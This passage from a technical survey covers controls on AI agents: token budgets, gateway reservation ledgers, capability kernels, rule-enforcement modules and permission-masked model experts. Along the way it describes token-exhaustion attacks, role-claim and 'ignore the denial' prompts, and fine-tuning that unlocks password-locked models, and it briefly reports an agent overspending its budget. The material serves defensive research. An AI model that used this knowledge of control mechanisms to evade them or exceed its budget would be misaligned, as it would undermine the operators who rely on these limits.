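The contract reduced token use by 90%, but the 50,000-token limit probably caused little of the reduction, since the average run with a contract used only 7% of that limit. The lower cap on rounds and the updates seem more likely explanations, but the experiment did not test them separately. A few very long runs also raised the average for runs without a contract, which had a standard deviation of about 73,000 tokens. The agents solved five fewer problems with contracts. This difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

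In another experiment, agents wrote urgent public messages in 24 crisis scenarios. Agents with a contract that set a quality threshold and limited revisions used 23% fewer tokens than agents without one, with no significant difference in quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted it.

To test the conservation law, Ye and Tan gave 50 research topics to a chain of three agents, a researcher, an analyst and a report writer, with a total budget of 100,000 tokens. The agents' budgets never added up to more than the total, which shows that the program divided the tokens correctly but not that the agents stayed within their shares. One agent used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 before the monitor halted it. If several agents exceeded their budgets like this, their combined use could exceed the total even though every allocation obeyed the law.

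The remaining experiment compared three types of contract on 50 logic puzzles:

| Contract | Reasoning effort | Time limit | Solved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | None | 30 seconds | 70% | 26% |
| Economical | Low | 60 seconds | 76% | 14% |
| Balanced | Medium | 90 seconds | 86% | 10% |

Users can trade resources for accuracy, as Ye and Tan conclude, but the added accuracy may not come from the extra reasoning. The balanced contract solved 16 percentage points more puzzles than the urgent one and timed out 16 points less often, so its longer time limit could account for the whole improvement.

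### One grant for each subtask

Ye and Tan's monitor counts tokens after they are used, which is how one agent could overspend by 40%. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Bounded Autonomy* by reserving the most a call could cost before sending it.

The host is a trusted program that loads a fixed plan of subtasks before the agent starts. The agent can decide how to carry out a subtask but cannot add subtasks or change their order. Suppose a customer wants to cancel an order and get a refund. The refund stays locked until the host finds the cancellation in the shop's own database. The host then issues a completion certificate, a record tied to this run and the cancellation subtask, which unlocks the refund. A message from the agent or a tool claiming that the order is cancelled does not unlock it.

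At the same point, the host removes the finished subtask's conversation from the agent's context and passes on a short summary that a program assembles from fixed fields. The agent therefore doesn't spend tokens rereading the cancellation conversation during the refund subtask.

Each subtask receives one grant of tokens when the agent starts it. The host bases the amount on earlier runs without attacks. It starts from a level that would have covered roughly 95% of past tasks and adjusts it for how far some tasks exceeded earlier estimates. If the first call could use more tokens than that, the host starts from the number the call could use instead, and then adds 2%. Retrying the subtask, restarting the agent or renaming either does not produce another grant.

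This arrangement suits work whose steps and results a program can recognize, such as changing a booking. It would be harder to use for the research assistant, because a program could confirm that the price table has a row for every year, but not that the prices are right. A new kind of request would also have no earlier runs on which to base its budget.

### A call in the budget ledger

Every model call passes through a gateway, which also holds the provider's keys so that the agent cannot spend tokens anywhere else. The gateway handles each call in four steps:

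1. **Reserve.** It calculates the call's maximum cost, which is the number of input tokens plus the longest answer allowed, and moves that amount out of the subtask's account.
2. **Dispatch.** It records that it is about to send the call, then sends it.
3. **Settle.** It charges the tokens that the provider reports, even if the answer was useless, and returns the rest of the reservation to the subtask.
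4. **Release.** It checks the result and any side effects before letting the agent see the answer.

Suppose the user's request has a cap of 100,000 tokens. The host holds 10,000 of these for recovery and grants 20,000 to one subtask. The subtask's first call has 6,000 tokens of input and an answer limit of 4,000, so the gateway reserves 10,000. The model writes only 1,500 tokens, so the call uses 7,500 and the remaining 2,500 go back to the subtask.

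| After this step | Spent | Reserved | Subtask | Unallocated | Recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Grant | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Reserve | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Settle | 7,500 | 0 | 12,500 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

If the subtask finishes here, its remaining 12,500 tokens return to the unallocated pool. Each step only moves tokens between accounts, so the total never changes.

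If the gateway loses its connection, it may be unclear whether the model ran. Chen and colleagues keep the reservation until someone establishes what happened, because resending the call could mean paying twice. *Agent libOS* releases the reservation if the call definitely never started. If the outcome remains unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the full amount.

Reservations also keep simultaneous calls from spending the same tokens. *Token Budgets* describes a test with three workers and a shared budget of 60 units, in which each call was estimated to use 31 units but used 23. If all three workers check the budget before any of them records its spending, each finds 60 units available and together they spend 69. With reservations, the first worker sets aside 31 units and leaves 29, so the second has to wait until the first call ends and returns 8. The check and the reservation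 must happen as one uninterrupted step, since otherwise two workers could both check the budget before either reserves its units.

### Why the bound needs a maximum answer length

The ledger keeps spending below the cap because no call can use more than its reservation, and the gateway sends a call only if an account can cover that reservation. Without an enforced limit on the answer's length, the gateway could not calculate how much to reserve. If it guessed and reserved 10,000 tokens, and the model wrote a 30,000-token answer, the call would use 36,000 tokens including its input. The subtask would have only 10,000 tokens left to cover the other 26,000, and a few calls like this could exceed the whole cap.

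The server that runs the model has to cut the answer off at the limit. The gateway also has to count the input the same way the provider does, so Chen and colleagues allow for a small margin of error. Their guarantee does not cover cases where the provider reports more tokens than the gateway reserved. The gateway then ends the run, but the excess is already on the bill.

A high answer limit reserves tokens that most calls never use. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the limit was about 16,000 tokens for one model and 32,000 for the other, so even a one-sentence reply required reserving at least that many tokens. When a budget is nearly spent, the gateway has to refuse calls that would probably have fit within it. A lower limit avoids some of these refusals but cuts off more long answers.

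The ledger counts tokens rather than money, and providers often charge more for output than for input. To cap spending in dollars, an operator would have to price the input and the longest possible answer separately before each reservation.

### A recovery pool with no refills

An attack or an ordinary fault can use up a subtask's token grant before the work is finished. If the host issued a new grant each time, an attacker could keep causing interruptions to get more tokens. If the host always gave up, it could lose a nearly finished task to one bad tool result.

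Chen and colleagues therefore set aside 10% of the cap at the start and allow at most three recovery attempts per run. All subtasks draw on the same pool, and nothing can add to it. The host may begin an attempt when a subtask runs out of tokens, when the gateway detects a loop without progress, or after a temporary fault such as a timeout. It first checks which actions took place, so that the agent doesn't issue a second refund. It then gives the agent a fresh context built from verified facts, without the material the gateway has withheld.

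### Results with and without attacks

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents mostly handle customer-service requests for simulated users. They compared it with an agent that followed the same plan of subtasks but had no certificates, token budgets, gateway or recovery pool.

| Without attack | Tasks completed, comparison agent | Tasks completed, Bounded Autonomy | Tokens, comparison agent | Tokens, Bounded Autonomy |
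|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 76% | 76% | 179,400 | 179,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83% | 86% | 139,300 | 137,400 |

The controls made little difference overall when there was no attack. With Qwen, token use rose by 9% on telecom tasks and fell by 20% on banking tasks. Some differences in task success are very small, such as the five-point drop on airline tasks with DeepSeek, which is one task out of 20.

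They then simulated three attacks, each at four strengths. The results for Qwen at the greatest strength were:

| Attack | Tokens, comparison agent | Tokens, Bounded Autonomy | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four long blocks of useless text that stay in the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| One tool result with 512 KiB of padding | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −3 points |
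| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

Token use followed the same pattern with DeepSeek. The padded tool result raised the comparison agent's use to about 720,000 tokens, compared with 186,000 under Bounded Autonomy. Bounded Autonomy saved far fewer tokens against the other two attacks. When the attacks were at their greatest strength, it completed fewer tasks than the comparison agent under all three.

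The large saving on padded results is less impressive than it looks because the comparison agent had no token budget. The gateway also limits the size of tool results, and that limit alone might have prevented much of the waste. Chen and colleagues did not test this limit separately or compare their system with a simple cap on the session.

The recovery pool made a large difference when tested separately. Across all strengths of attack, Qwen completed 58% of tasks with recovery and 21% without it when useless text stayed in the conversation. The figures were 64% and 23% for padded results, and 55% and 31% for false errors. The attempts used less than 40% of the pool on average.

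The budget kept spending down, but an attacker could still stop many tasks from being completed. When the attack used the long blocks of text at full strength, Qwen completed only 43% of tasks under Bounded Autonomy, compared with 76% without an attack.

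## Can one mechanism govern both access and resources?

A token that grants a right could also state a budget, so designers would not have to build two systems. But resources, unlike rights, run out with use. If the planner gives two search workers copies of a token with a 5-dollar budget, they can spend 10 dollars between them unless something tracks their combined spending.

### Two workers with the same five dollars

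Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) has a field for a spending ceiling. Suppose the planner holds an AIP token with a ceiling of $5 and delegates to two search workers, each of which may buy market reports. A delegation may not raise the ceiling, so $5 for each worker is acceptable. If *B* is the planner's ceiling and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the workers', the rule is only that

*b*₁ ≤ *B* and *b*₂ ≤ *B*.

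Protecting the $5 would require enforcing Ye and Tan's conservation law, *b*₁ + *b*₂ ≤ *B*. A report seller cannot check whether the law holds, because it sees only the delegation chain of the worker buying from it.

Lowering each ceiling to $2.50 corrects the sum, but a worker can still overspend by showing the same token to two sellers, or to one seller twice, and buying a $2.50 report each time. Signatures don't prevent this double spending, because a copy of a signed token has the same valid signature as the original.

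The token could instead name an account. Every copy then draws on the same $5, and whoever keeps the account refuses purchases once the money is gone, as the gateway's budget ledger does. But sellers can no longer approve purchases on their own, because they can verify a signature offline but have to ask the account's keeper how much is left.

### Banks and meters in KeyKOS

Capability operating systems have kept such accounts for decades. Tymshare, the company in the story of the compiler and the billing file, began developing one called KeyKOS in 1975, and it went into production in 1983. *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, by Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, reports that the company wanted more accurate accounting than any existing system offered, and security between customers who did not trust each other. Capabilities in KeyKOS are called keys. A program can copy the keys it holds,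 but only the kernel can create new ones.

Programs get storage from a space bank, which hands out pages of 4,096 bytes and records which ones are in use. Bomberger and colleagues describe a department that buys a megabyte and receives a key to a bank with 256 pages. The department can give a copy of that key to every program it runs, but the programs must share those 256 pages. In *KeyKOS Architecture*, Hardy (1985) explains that a bank can have smaller banks under it, each with its own limit, and that one operation reclaims everything ever taken from a bank. The planner could therefore give the code runner its own bank and later recover all of that memory, including any the plotting program had lost track of.

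Meters do the same for processor time. A program cannot run without a key to a valid meter, so the same mechanism grants the right to run and limits running time. Meters form a tree, and a running program counts down its own meter and every meter above it. When any of these meters reaches zero, the program stops and the kernel calls that meter's keeper, a separate program that can refill the meter so the stopped program can continue. Refilling requires a more powerful key than running does, so a program with only the weaker key cannot grant itself more time.

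Suppose the planner's meter holds 10 seconds, and the planner creates a meter of 8 seconds for each of two search workers:

| | Planner's meter | First worker's meter | Second worker's meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| First worker runs for 8 seconds | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Second worker runs for 2 seconds | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The second worker stops with 6 seconds left on its own meter because the planner's is empty. The workers' limits add up to 16 seconds, which would violate Ye and Tan's law, but together the workers cannot use more than 10 unless a keeper adds time. This arrangement suits workers that seldom need their full allowance, but no worker can rely on getting the time its meter shows.

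The KeyKOS kernel implements meters and pages, but space banks are programs outside the kernel. A storage limit therefore depends on the bank's code as well as the kernel's, so the bank is part of the trusted base.

### Memory and processor time in seL4

A newer capability kernel, seL4, leaves even more decisions about memory to other programs. It keeps only the memory for its own fixed data and gives the first program capabilities for all the rest (Heiser, *seL4*, 2026). Before using any of this free, "untyped" memory, a program must convert it into a particular kind of object, such as a frame that stores the program's data or a record that the kernel needs to run a new thread.

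Most kernels take the memory for such records from a common pool, which one program can exhaust by starting thousands of others. Under seL4, a program must supply that memory from its own share. If the search worker keeps starting helpers until its memory runs out, the planner still has all of its own. Revoking a capability also cancels every capability derived from it. When the owner revokes the original capability for an object, the object's memory becomes untyped again, so one operation both withdraws access and recovers the memory.

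One version of seL4 limits processor time with objects called scheduling contexts. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 MCS pre-release (10.1.1-mcs)* describes them as a budget and a period, and every thread needs one to run. In Heiser's example, a network driver may use 2 microseconds in every 10, which leaves 80% of the processor for more important work. The budget refills each period, so a scheduling context limits only the rate of use, as Linux's processor limit does. A KeyKOS meter instead holds a fixed amount of processor time.

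A thread can also lend its scheduling context to a service that has none of its own, so the service runs on the caller's processor time. If the memory store instead used its own time to answer every caller, a search worker could use up all of that time by sending requests. This would be a confused deputy problem involving processor time instead of files.

Both kernels can keep these accounts because every page of memory and every slice of processor time passes through them. Tokens used on a provider's server and dollars spent with a report seller do not, so tracking them still requires a gateway.

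### What researchers have proved about seL4

The developers of seL4 finished the first proof of its correctness in 2009. By Heiser's account, it took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to cover 8,500 lines of C code. A computer program checks every step. The work now covers five properties, which the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes. The Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists most of the assumptions:

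| Property | What follows | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The C code does exactly what the specification says | The hardware, the start-up code and about 340 lines of assembly code work correctly |
| Binary correctness | The machine code does what the C code says | The developer used supported compiler settings |
| Integrity | A program cannot change data without authorization | Isolated components have no write access to each other at the start |
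| Availability | A program cannot interfere with others' access to resources | The initial set-up meets the theorem's conditions |
| Confidentiality | A program cannot learn information without authorization | Nothing leaks through channels missing from the model, such as timing |

The lower rows also depend on the assumptions in the first row. None of the properties guarantees that the permissions are sensible. If the first program gives the search worker a capability for the user's private files, the kernel will correctly let the worker read them.

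These results do not cover most machines that run AI systems. Heiser notes that the verification covers only one processor core, although work on multiple cores is under way. The Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists only functional correctness for x64, the usual type of server processor. The proofs also assume that devices with direct memory access, such as graphics processors, behave properly. An operator could still run a small gateway on a separate machine that meets the conditions.

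The proofs for scheduling contexts are newer. In March, Heiser expected them in 2027, but the Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced in July that the proof of functional correctness was complete for one type of processor, 64-bit RISC-V. This proof shows that the code follows its specification, but does not by itself show that the specification stops one component from taking another's time.

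The record so far supports the proofs. The seL4 Foundation knows of no functional defect in verified code since 2009, while the unverified parts have had several kinds of defect. The work on scheduling contexts uncovered bugs, and *seL4 News* reports that version 17.0.0 fixed security problems in unverified code, including some that Anthropic had found.

### Programs that pay rent

An operating system can track memory use exactly and still give memory to the wrong program. In 1988, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed using a market to allocate computing resources, an approach they called agoric computing, after the Greek word for marketplace. Software objects would own money, charge each other for services, and pay for the memory and processor time they used.

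In the research assistant, the memory store would pay rent for the space each old note occupies and charge the planner for reading it. The store would drop any note that nobody would pay to keep. The search worker and the code runner would bid for processor time, and the more urgent job would bid higher. Capabilities would provide the property rights, because an object could not take another's memory or money without holding a reference to it. This joins access and resources more closely than KeyKOS does, since the planner can learn from the price what its request costs everyone else.

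One company did build on these ideas. A participant in the online discussion *Questions about KeyKOS* recalls that KeyKOS's meters inspired a resource bank at Agorics in the 1990s. But the approach never spread, for several likely reasons:

- Setting a price takes work. Programs request memory and processor time so often that bargaining over each request could cost more than better allocation would save.
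- Most programs that share a machine serve the same owner. They have no conflict of interest for a market to resolve, and an ordinary scheduler can simply follow the owner's priorities.
- An object that holds the only copy of some data is a monopolist. If it tries to maximize its profit, it will charge too much, and its customers will waste memory on copies of their own.
- Developers would have had to rewrite their software for secure systems that few people used.

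Markets for computing did develop on a larger scale, and cloud companies now rent out processor time and memory by the second. The first two objections are also weaker for language models. A model call can cost several cents and take several seconds, so a price check adds little to either, and agents that work for different companies do have conflicting interests. The monopoly problem would remain, and a market still needs someone to prevent double spending.

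### Packages and pointers

Miller has since helped apply object capabilities to AI safety. *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches* (2023), by Allison Duettmann, presents work with Miller and Christine Peterson that treats alignment as a problem of secure cooperation between humans and AI systems. People cooperate safely partly because they respect boundaries, such as fences and the need for consent. Object-capability programming gives software similar boundaries, because one object can affect another only by sending it a request, and the receiver's code determines how it responds.

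Duettmann's main example is a parcel delivery. A customer who lets a courier into the house to collect a package risks the theft of anything inside, but one who hands over the package risks only the package. A clerk who receives it can deliver it or pass it on to a courier. Software objects delegate in the same way, by passing on a pointer that both identifies an object and permits its use.

The comparison works for rights but not for resources. A clerk who hands over a package no longer has it, whereas a program that passes on a pointer usually keeps a copy. The proposal does not include a way to limit what the receivers consume, or a proof. It also leaves open how to extend the mathematical definition of a boundary, which Andrew Critch has worked on, to everyday mechanisms such as spoken consent or an administrator's login.

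### Computing permits that expire

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, suggest making computation depend on credentials. A graphics processor would need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep running, an idea they credit to Anthony Aguirre. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them among its machines. If the tokens expired quickly, the regulator could shut down every AI system that depended on them by no longer issuing them.

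They don't say how to stop a project from running two processors on copies of one token. A designer could make each token valid only for one named processor during one hour. A copy would be useless on any other processor, and presenting it twice to the named one would still allow only that hour of use. This would turn the resource into a right that is harmless to copy, without needing a central account. But every processor would need a clock and an identity that its owner could not alter, and the project could not move unused hours to another machine.

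Tegmark and Omohundro list the token supply and expiring tokens as applications that others should develop. They also ask whether someone could write a formal specification of least privilege for hardware to enforce. None of these is a proved result. The specification may be the hardest part, since it would have to define which rights a task needs, and a user's request often leaves that unclear.

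They argue more broadly that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They add that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, because computers have a finite number of states. This is correct for a complete description of a finite system, since checking every state would either confirm the property or find a violation. But the check could take far too long, and its result applies to the real machine only if the description is accurate.

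### The Governable AI proof

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does offer a proof. It considers an AI that controls a critical system, such as a car, and is as intelligent and malicious as possible. The AI's commands go to a rule enforcement module on a separate device, which replaces any forbidden command with a safe one or with no action. The developers sign the module and policymakers sign the rules. A security chip helps the device verify both signatures before it uses the module and rules.

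The proof writes *rectify*(*c*, *r*, *s*) for the command that results when the module applies rules *r* to command *c* in state *s*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If a file passes the signature check, it is identical to the file that someone signed with the correct private key.
2. The module that is running is therefore the one its developers signed.
3. The rules it loads, *q*, are likewise the ones the policymakers signed.
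4. The developers' module computes *rectify* correctly, so its output is *rectify*(*c*, *q*, *s*).
5. For every command and every state, *rectify*(*c*, *q*, *s*) is acceptable, so the output is always acceptable.

Steps 2 and 3 follow from the cryptography: the AI cannot substitute its own module or rules, provided the device performs the checks and the private keys stay secret. Step 4 assumes that the module has no bugs, which Wang and colleagues consider achievable because the module is small and simple enough to verify. Step 5, that the rules are safe, assumes that people can write adequate rules and that the signed ones are adequate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the quality of the rules is outside their scope.

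The proof also assumes that no two files have the same hash. Some must, because there are more possible files than hashes, but finding two that do should take an infeasible amount of computation. The result therefore applies to an AI with unlimited knowledge but limited computing power.

The formal steps cover only what comes out of the module, so they don't establish that the AI has no other route to the brakes and steering. For that, Wang and colleagues argue informally that the device's operating system gives only the module access to the controls. Their prototype uses Linux, and the security chip helps to detect changes to it. But even an unchanged copy of Linux can have flaws, and Heiser cites about ten critical exploits a year, so a verified kernel would be a better foundation.

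In the experiments, Linux blocked altered files from loading and prevented another process from opening the controls. GPT-4o-mini planned routes on small maps. Without the module, its success rate fell from 90% on 3×3 maps to 10% on 7×7 maps, but with the module it was 100% on every size. The module returned a list of the moves that left the road and let the model try again, so some of the improvement probably came from the feedback and extra attempts.

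To enforce a budget, the module would need a spending counter that the AI could not change. Wang and colleagues give the module's decision logic no memory, to make verification easier, so its decisions depend only on the current command, rules and state. A rule could therefore refuse any single payment above $5, but it could refuse a second payment of $5 only if the state included the counter's total.

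## Can the check be built into the neural network?

A gateway can block a call to a model, but once it allows the call, the caller can use all of the model's abilities. In the research assistant, the planner and the search worker might share one model on one server, and the operator might want only the planner to have some extra ability, such as skill with the company's internal tools. The operator could run two models, but would then have to train, store and serve both. Several research groups have instead tried to divide a single network by permission.

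Some methods train the model to answer differently when it sees a password. The whole network runs either way, so the restriction depends on learned behavior. Other methods structure the network so that it uses certain parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) only when the caller is authorized. An ordinary program can enforce this rule, and an auditor can count how often the enforcement fails.

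### A password in the prompt

*SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of the password approach. The key is a string of ten random tokens, which an authorized user adds to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. The training data contains a detailed answer and a refusal for each restricted question. During fine-tuning, a short period of further training, the model learns to prefer the answer when the key is present and the refusal when it is not. Attackers use much the same method to plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor, in a model.

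In a test on medical questions, a version of Llama 3 correctly chose between answering and refusing 99.8% of the time. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 65.2% to 63.9%. Liu and colleagues also tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the model always refused. This is weak evidence of security, because nobody would expect to guess ten random tokens. An attacker would more likely steal the key, which works for anyone who has it, or bypass it. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on a few examples unlocked password-protected models. SudoLM also has only one key and two levels of access, and replacing a leaked key would require retraining the model.

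In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) replaced the key with a job role, which the system inserts before each question. They trained models on data for imaginary companies with 20 roles. Depending on the model and the data, the fine-tuned language models wrongly granted 20–50% of unauthorized requests on average. The models usually rejected roles from outside the company, but often granted requests from employees who asked for something above their level. They also accepted about half of the requests with a malformed role, such as "1..2" instead of "1.2". A few lines of ordinary code would catch every malformed role. Deciding which questions belong to which job takes some understanding of language, so a model could sort the questions and a program could compare the roles.

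Other designs change what the key does or remove it. Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, scrambles the model's internal state. The right key cancels the scrambling, and without that key the output is close to useless. *Locket* (2025) describes small add-ons that make a model refuse particular kinds of request. Its users hold no secret that could be stolen.

### Steering the model's internal state

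Each layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The same question produces recognizably different activations when the prompt gives the user different permissions, and two related methods from 2026 use this difference. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one that computes the average activations for each permission class. When a request looks risky, the method pushes its activations towards the average for the user's own class and away from those for forbidden classes. With this method, attackers who pretended to have another role succeeded 8–10% of the time, compared with 28–31% when the prompt only stated the rules.

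In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a small adjustment to the model's activations for each permission level. On questions about medical organizations' documents, one model using their better version leaked restricted information in none of its answers, and another did in 2.5%. With rules in the prompt instead, the rates were 9.0% and 42.2%. They offer no formal guarantee and recommend the method as an addition to ordinary access control. That seems right, because the model has already read the restricted information before the adjustment takes effect. The permission levels covered separate data fields, so a program could often delete a restricted field, such as a patient's ID number, before the model reads the record.

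### A private pool of experts

*Policy-Masked Private Experts* (Huang and Singh, August 2026) takes the other approach and controls which parameters run. It starts with a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers contain many interchangeable blocks called experts. For each token, a small part of the layer called a router scores every expert, and only the few with the highest scores run. Most experts are therefore already idle at any moment, and Huang and Singh add a rule about which experts the router may choose.

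They copy the design of the existing experts to create a second, private pool in two of the model's layers. Training changes only the private experts and the part of the router that scores them. Everything else stays frozen. When a request arrives, a program outside the model reads a trusted record of whether the caller is authorized, which in the research assistant could come from the gateway after it has checked the planner's credential. The program sets τ = 1 for an authorized caller and τ = 0 for anyone else. It then gives each expert *e* a mask value:

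- *m*(*e*) = 0 if τ = 1 and *e* is private
- *m*(*e*) = 0 if τ = 0 and *e* is public
- *m*(*e*) = −∞ in every other case

The layer adds the mask to the router's scores *z*(*e*) and runs the *k* experts with the highest values of *z*(*e*) + *m*(*e*). Suppose a layer has two public and two private experts and runs one of them for each token:

| Expert | Router's score | Score if denied | Score if authorized |
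|---|---|---|---|
| Public A | 2.1 | 2.1 (runs) | −∞ |
| Public B | 0.4 | 0.4 | −∞ |
| Private C | 3.0 | −∞ | 3.0 (runs) |
| Private D | 1.2 | −∞ | 1.2 |

Private C has the highest score, but it cannot run on a denied request. If the mask instead subtracted a fixed penalty, such as 5 points, a prompt that raised C's score far enough could still get C selected. The mask has to come before the selection for the same reason. An authorized request uses only private experts in these two layers, so any request logged as using both pools has gone wrong.

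The system denies access unless the record contains one particular entry with the logical value "true". If the entry is missing or misspelled, or contains the word "true" as text, the caller gets only the public experts. A user who types "I am an administrator" does not gain access, because the program does not use the prompt to decide access. The server also does not reuse stored results from an authorized request for an unauthorized one.

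Huang and Singh separate three claims that are easy to confuse: that no private expert runs on a denied request, that training the private experts leaves the public parameters unchanged, and that the private experts add a useful ability. Any of these could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own test.

### What ran on denied requests

To test the mask, Huang and Singh wrote 64 scenarios for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, to which they had added 32 private experts. In some, the user claimed a higher role or told the model to ignore the denial. Others involved damaged authorization records, batches that mixed permitted and denied requests, or permission that changed from one request to the next. The scenarios required 152 decisions, and no private expert ran in any of the 96 that should have been denials.

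The routing code writes its own log, so a bug in that code could also make the log wrong. Huang and Singh therefore attached separate counters, called hooks, to the 32 private experts. The hooks recorded 931 calls with 11,616 rows of input, the same total as the log. They recorded no calls during the denied requests they monitored. When the researchers allowed a request, denied it and allowed it again, the second allowed run used the same private experts and produced the same output as the first.

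The scenarios in which users argue with the model are weaker tests than they seem, because the access decision ignores the prompt. The mixed batches and changing permissions are better tests, because ordinary programming mistakes can let one request's permission affect another's. The result still depends on a large trusted base, including the service that identifies callers, the routing code and the machine.

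The experiments also supported the second claim. Huang and Singh computed a fingerprint of the public parameters before and after three training runs, and it never changed, although all 32 private experts did. They repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek model. The public parameters again stayed the same, and no private expert ran on a denied request.

Comparing the model's answers would have been a poor substitute for these measurements, because an auditor who looked only at the text might have wrongly suspected a leak. On one benchmark, the answers to denied requests differed from those of the original public model in 99 of 100 cases, although only public experts had run. Huang and Singh had generated the two sets of answers in separate batches, which can introduce small numerical differences, and a small difference early in an answer can change everything after it.

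### What the private experts added

The private experts were trained to call tools correctly, and their value depended on the test:

| Test | Tasks | Success with public experts | Success with private experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, tasks similar to the training data | 100 | 56% | 61% |
| Qwen, separate tool-use benchmark | 75 | 50.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen, sealed benchmark | 160 | 15.0% | 14.4% |
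| DeepSeek, tasks similar to the training data | 100 | 9% | 36% |

The gain of 5 percentage points in the first row comes from five tasks that only the private experts solved. The public experts solved no tasks that the private experts failed. If the two pools were equally good, all five differences would favour the private pool about one time in 32, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The evidence for the 21.3-point gain on the separate benchmark is much stronger, because the private experts did better on all 16 tasks where the outcomes differed. When three AI models graded the answers without being told which pool had produced them, the gain was 18.7 points.

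The sealed benchmark consisted of tool-use problems with complicated constraints. Huang and Singh fixed the model, the scoring and the statistics before opening it, and they opened it only once. The private experts solved 23 problems and the public experts solved 24. The mask worked perfectly during this test, but the ability it protected gave no advantage on these problems. An operator who wants to sell or restrict access to private experts would need to measure how much they improve results on the customers' own tasks.

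Blocking a module inside the network does not remove permission to use tools, even when the module contributes a lot. A request that is denied the module still reaches a model that can attempt a tool call, so the gateway still has to check that call.

### The adapter that kept running

A developer could add the same skill with an adapter, a set of small matrices trained alongside the existing parameters. Huang and Singh trained one of almost exactly the same size as their private pool. It scored 70.7% on the separate benchmark, about the same as the pool, but showed no improvement on the tasks similar to its training data. They later put the adapter behind a switch that should have turned it off for denied requests, and attached hooks to its matrices.

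The hooks recorded 2,887,794 calls when access was allowed and 1,225 when it was denied. The second count is only 0.04% of the first, but it should have been zero. Denying access lowered success on the separate benchmark from 72.0% to 54.7%, close to the public model's 50.7%, so someone who checked only the scores would probably have concluded that the switch worked.

The adapter's position made such calls possible. Its matrices are attached to the public experts. Those experts must still run on denied requests, so the software has to skip the adapter each time one of them runs. But the private experts form a separate branch, which the mask removes before the router chooses.

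Huang and Singh do not identify which part of the software made the 1,225 calls. Each adapted expert has three pairs of matrices, so a normal run should add six calls, and the total for allowed requests is a multiple of six. But 1,225 is odd, so at least one matrix must have run without its partner. These look more like stray calls from somewhere in the software than whole requests getting past the switch. The experiment is a reason to measure what runs, but it does not prove that adapters are unsafe, because a better switch might well fix the problem.

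### Experts that their owners can withdraw

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses removable experts to solve a data ownership problem. A newspaper may be willing to let a model learn from its archive, but not to hand over the archive or lose the right to withdraw later. Each data owner starts from the same public model, freezes it, and trains one new expert on its own data, along with a short list of numbers that the router uses to recognize suitable text. Without retraining the model, the developer can combine the experts by placing their lists side by side in one router, and can remove an expert by deleting it and its list.

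Shi and colleagues combined a public model of 7 billion parameters with seven such experts, for subjects including news, mathematics and code. Removing the news expert lowered the model's score for writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks. The removal is thorough in the sense that the owner's data never changed the shared parameters.

The withdrawal removes what the archive contributed, as the newspaper asked, but it does not remove the ability to write news. The public model alone scored 76.0 on that test, although Shi and colleagues had excluded news articles from its training data, and the full model scored 80.7.

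The expert can also reveal some of its training data while it is in use. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and counted how many each model could continue almost word for word. A combined model with the mathematics expert could do this for 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for a public model that had not been trained on them. They recommend that owners of sensitive data use a training method with formal privacy guarantees.

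FlexOlmo controls which experts a model includes but does not specify how to decide which users may use them. A server could combine it with a mask like Huang and Singh's, so that a newspaper's staff could use the newspaper's expert but other customers could not.

### A secret arrangement of published weights

Users who run the model on their own machines can delete the mask, so it protects nothing there. A developer who publishes a model's weights (its parameters) can release the private experts only to authorized users, but those files are large and easy to pass on. El Feghali and colleagues propose publishing all the weights and keeping only their correct arrangement secret.

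Their key is a list of swaps. It exchanges small working units between layers, which together make up about 5% of the parameters, and leaves every value unchanged. Without the key, the published model works as an ordinary public model. With the key, the same numbers in a different order form a second model with extra abilities. Nobody can add this to a finished model, since rearranging its parts would wreck it, so the two arrangements have to learn together:

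1. During the main training, both arrangements learn from public data. The swappable parameters learn only from the keyed arrangement's mistakes, so the public arrangement comes to rely mostly on the other 95%.
2. During private training, the developer freezes that 95% and trains the swappable parameters on the private data, in their keyed arrangement. A penalty discourages any change in how the public arrangement behaves.

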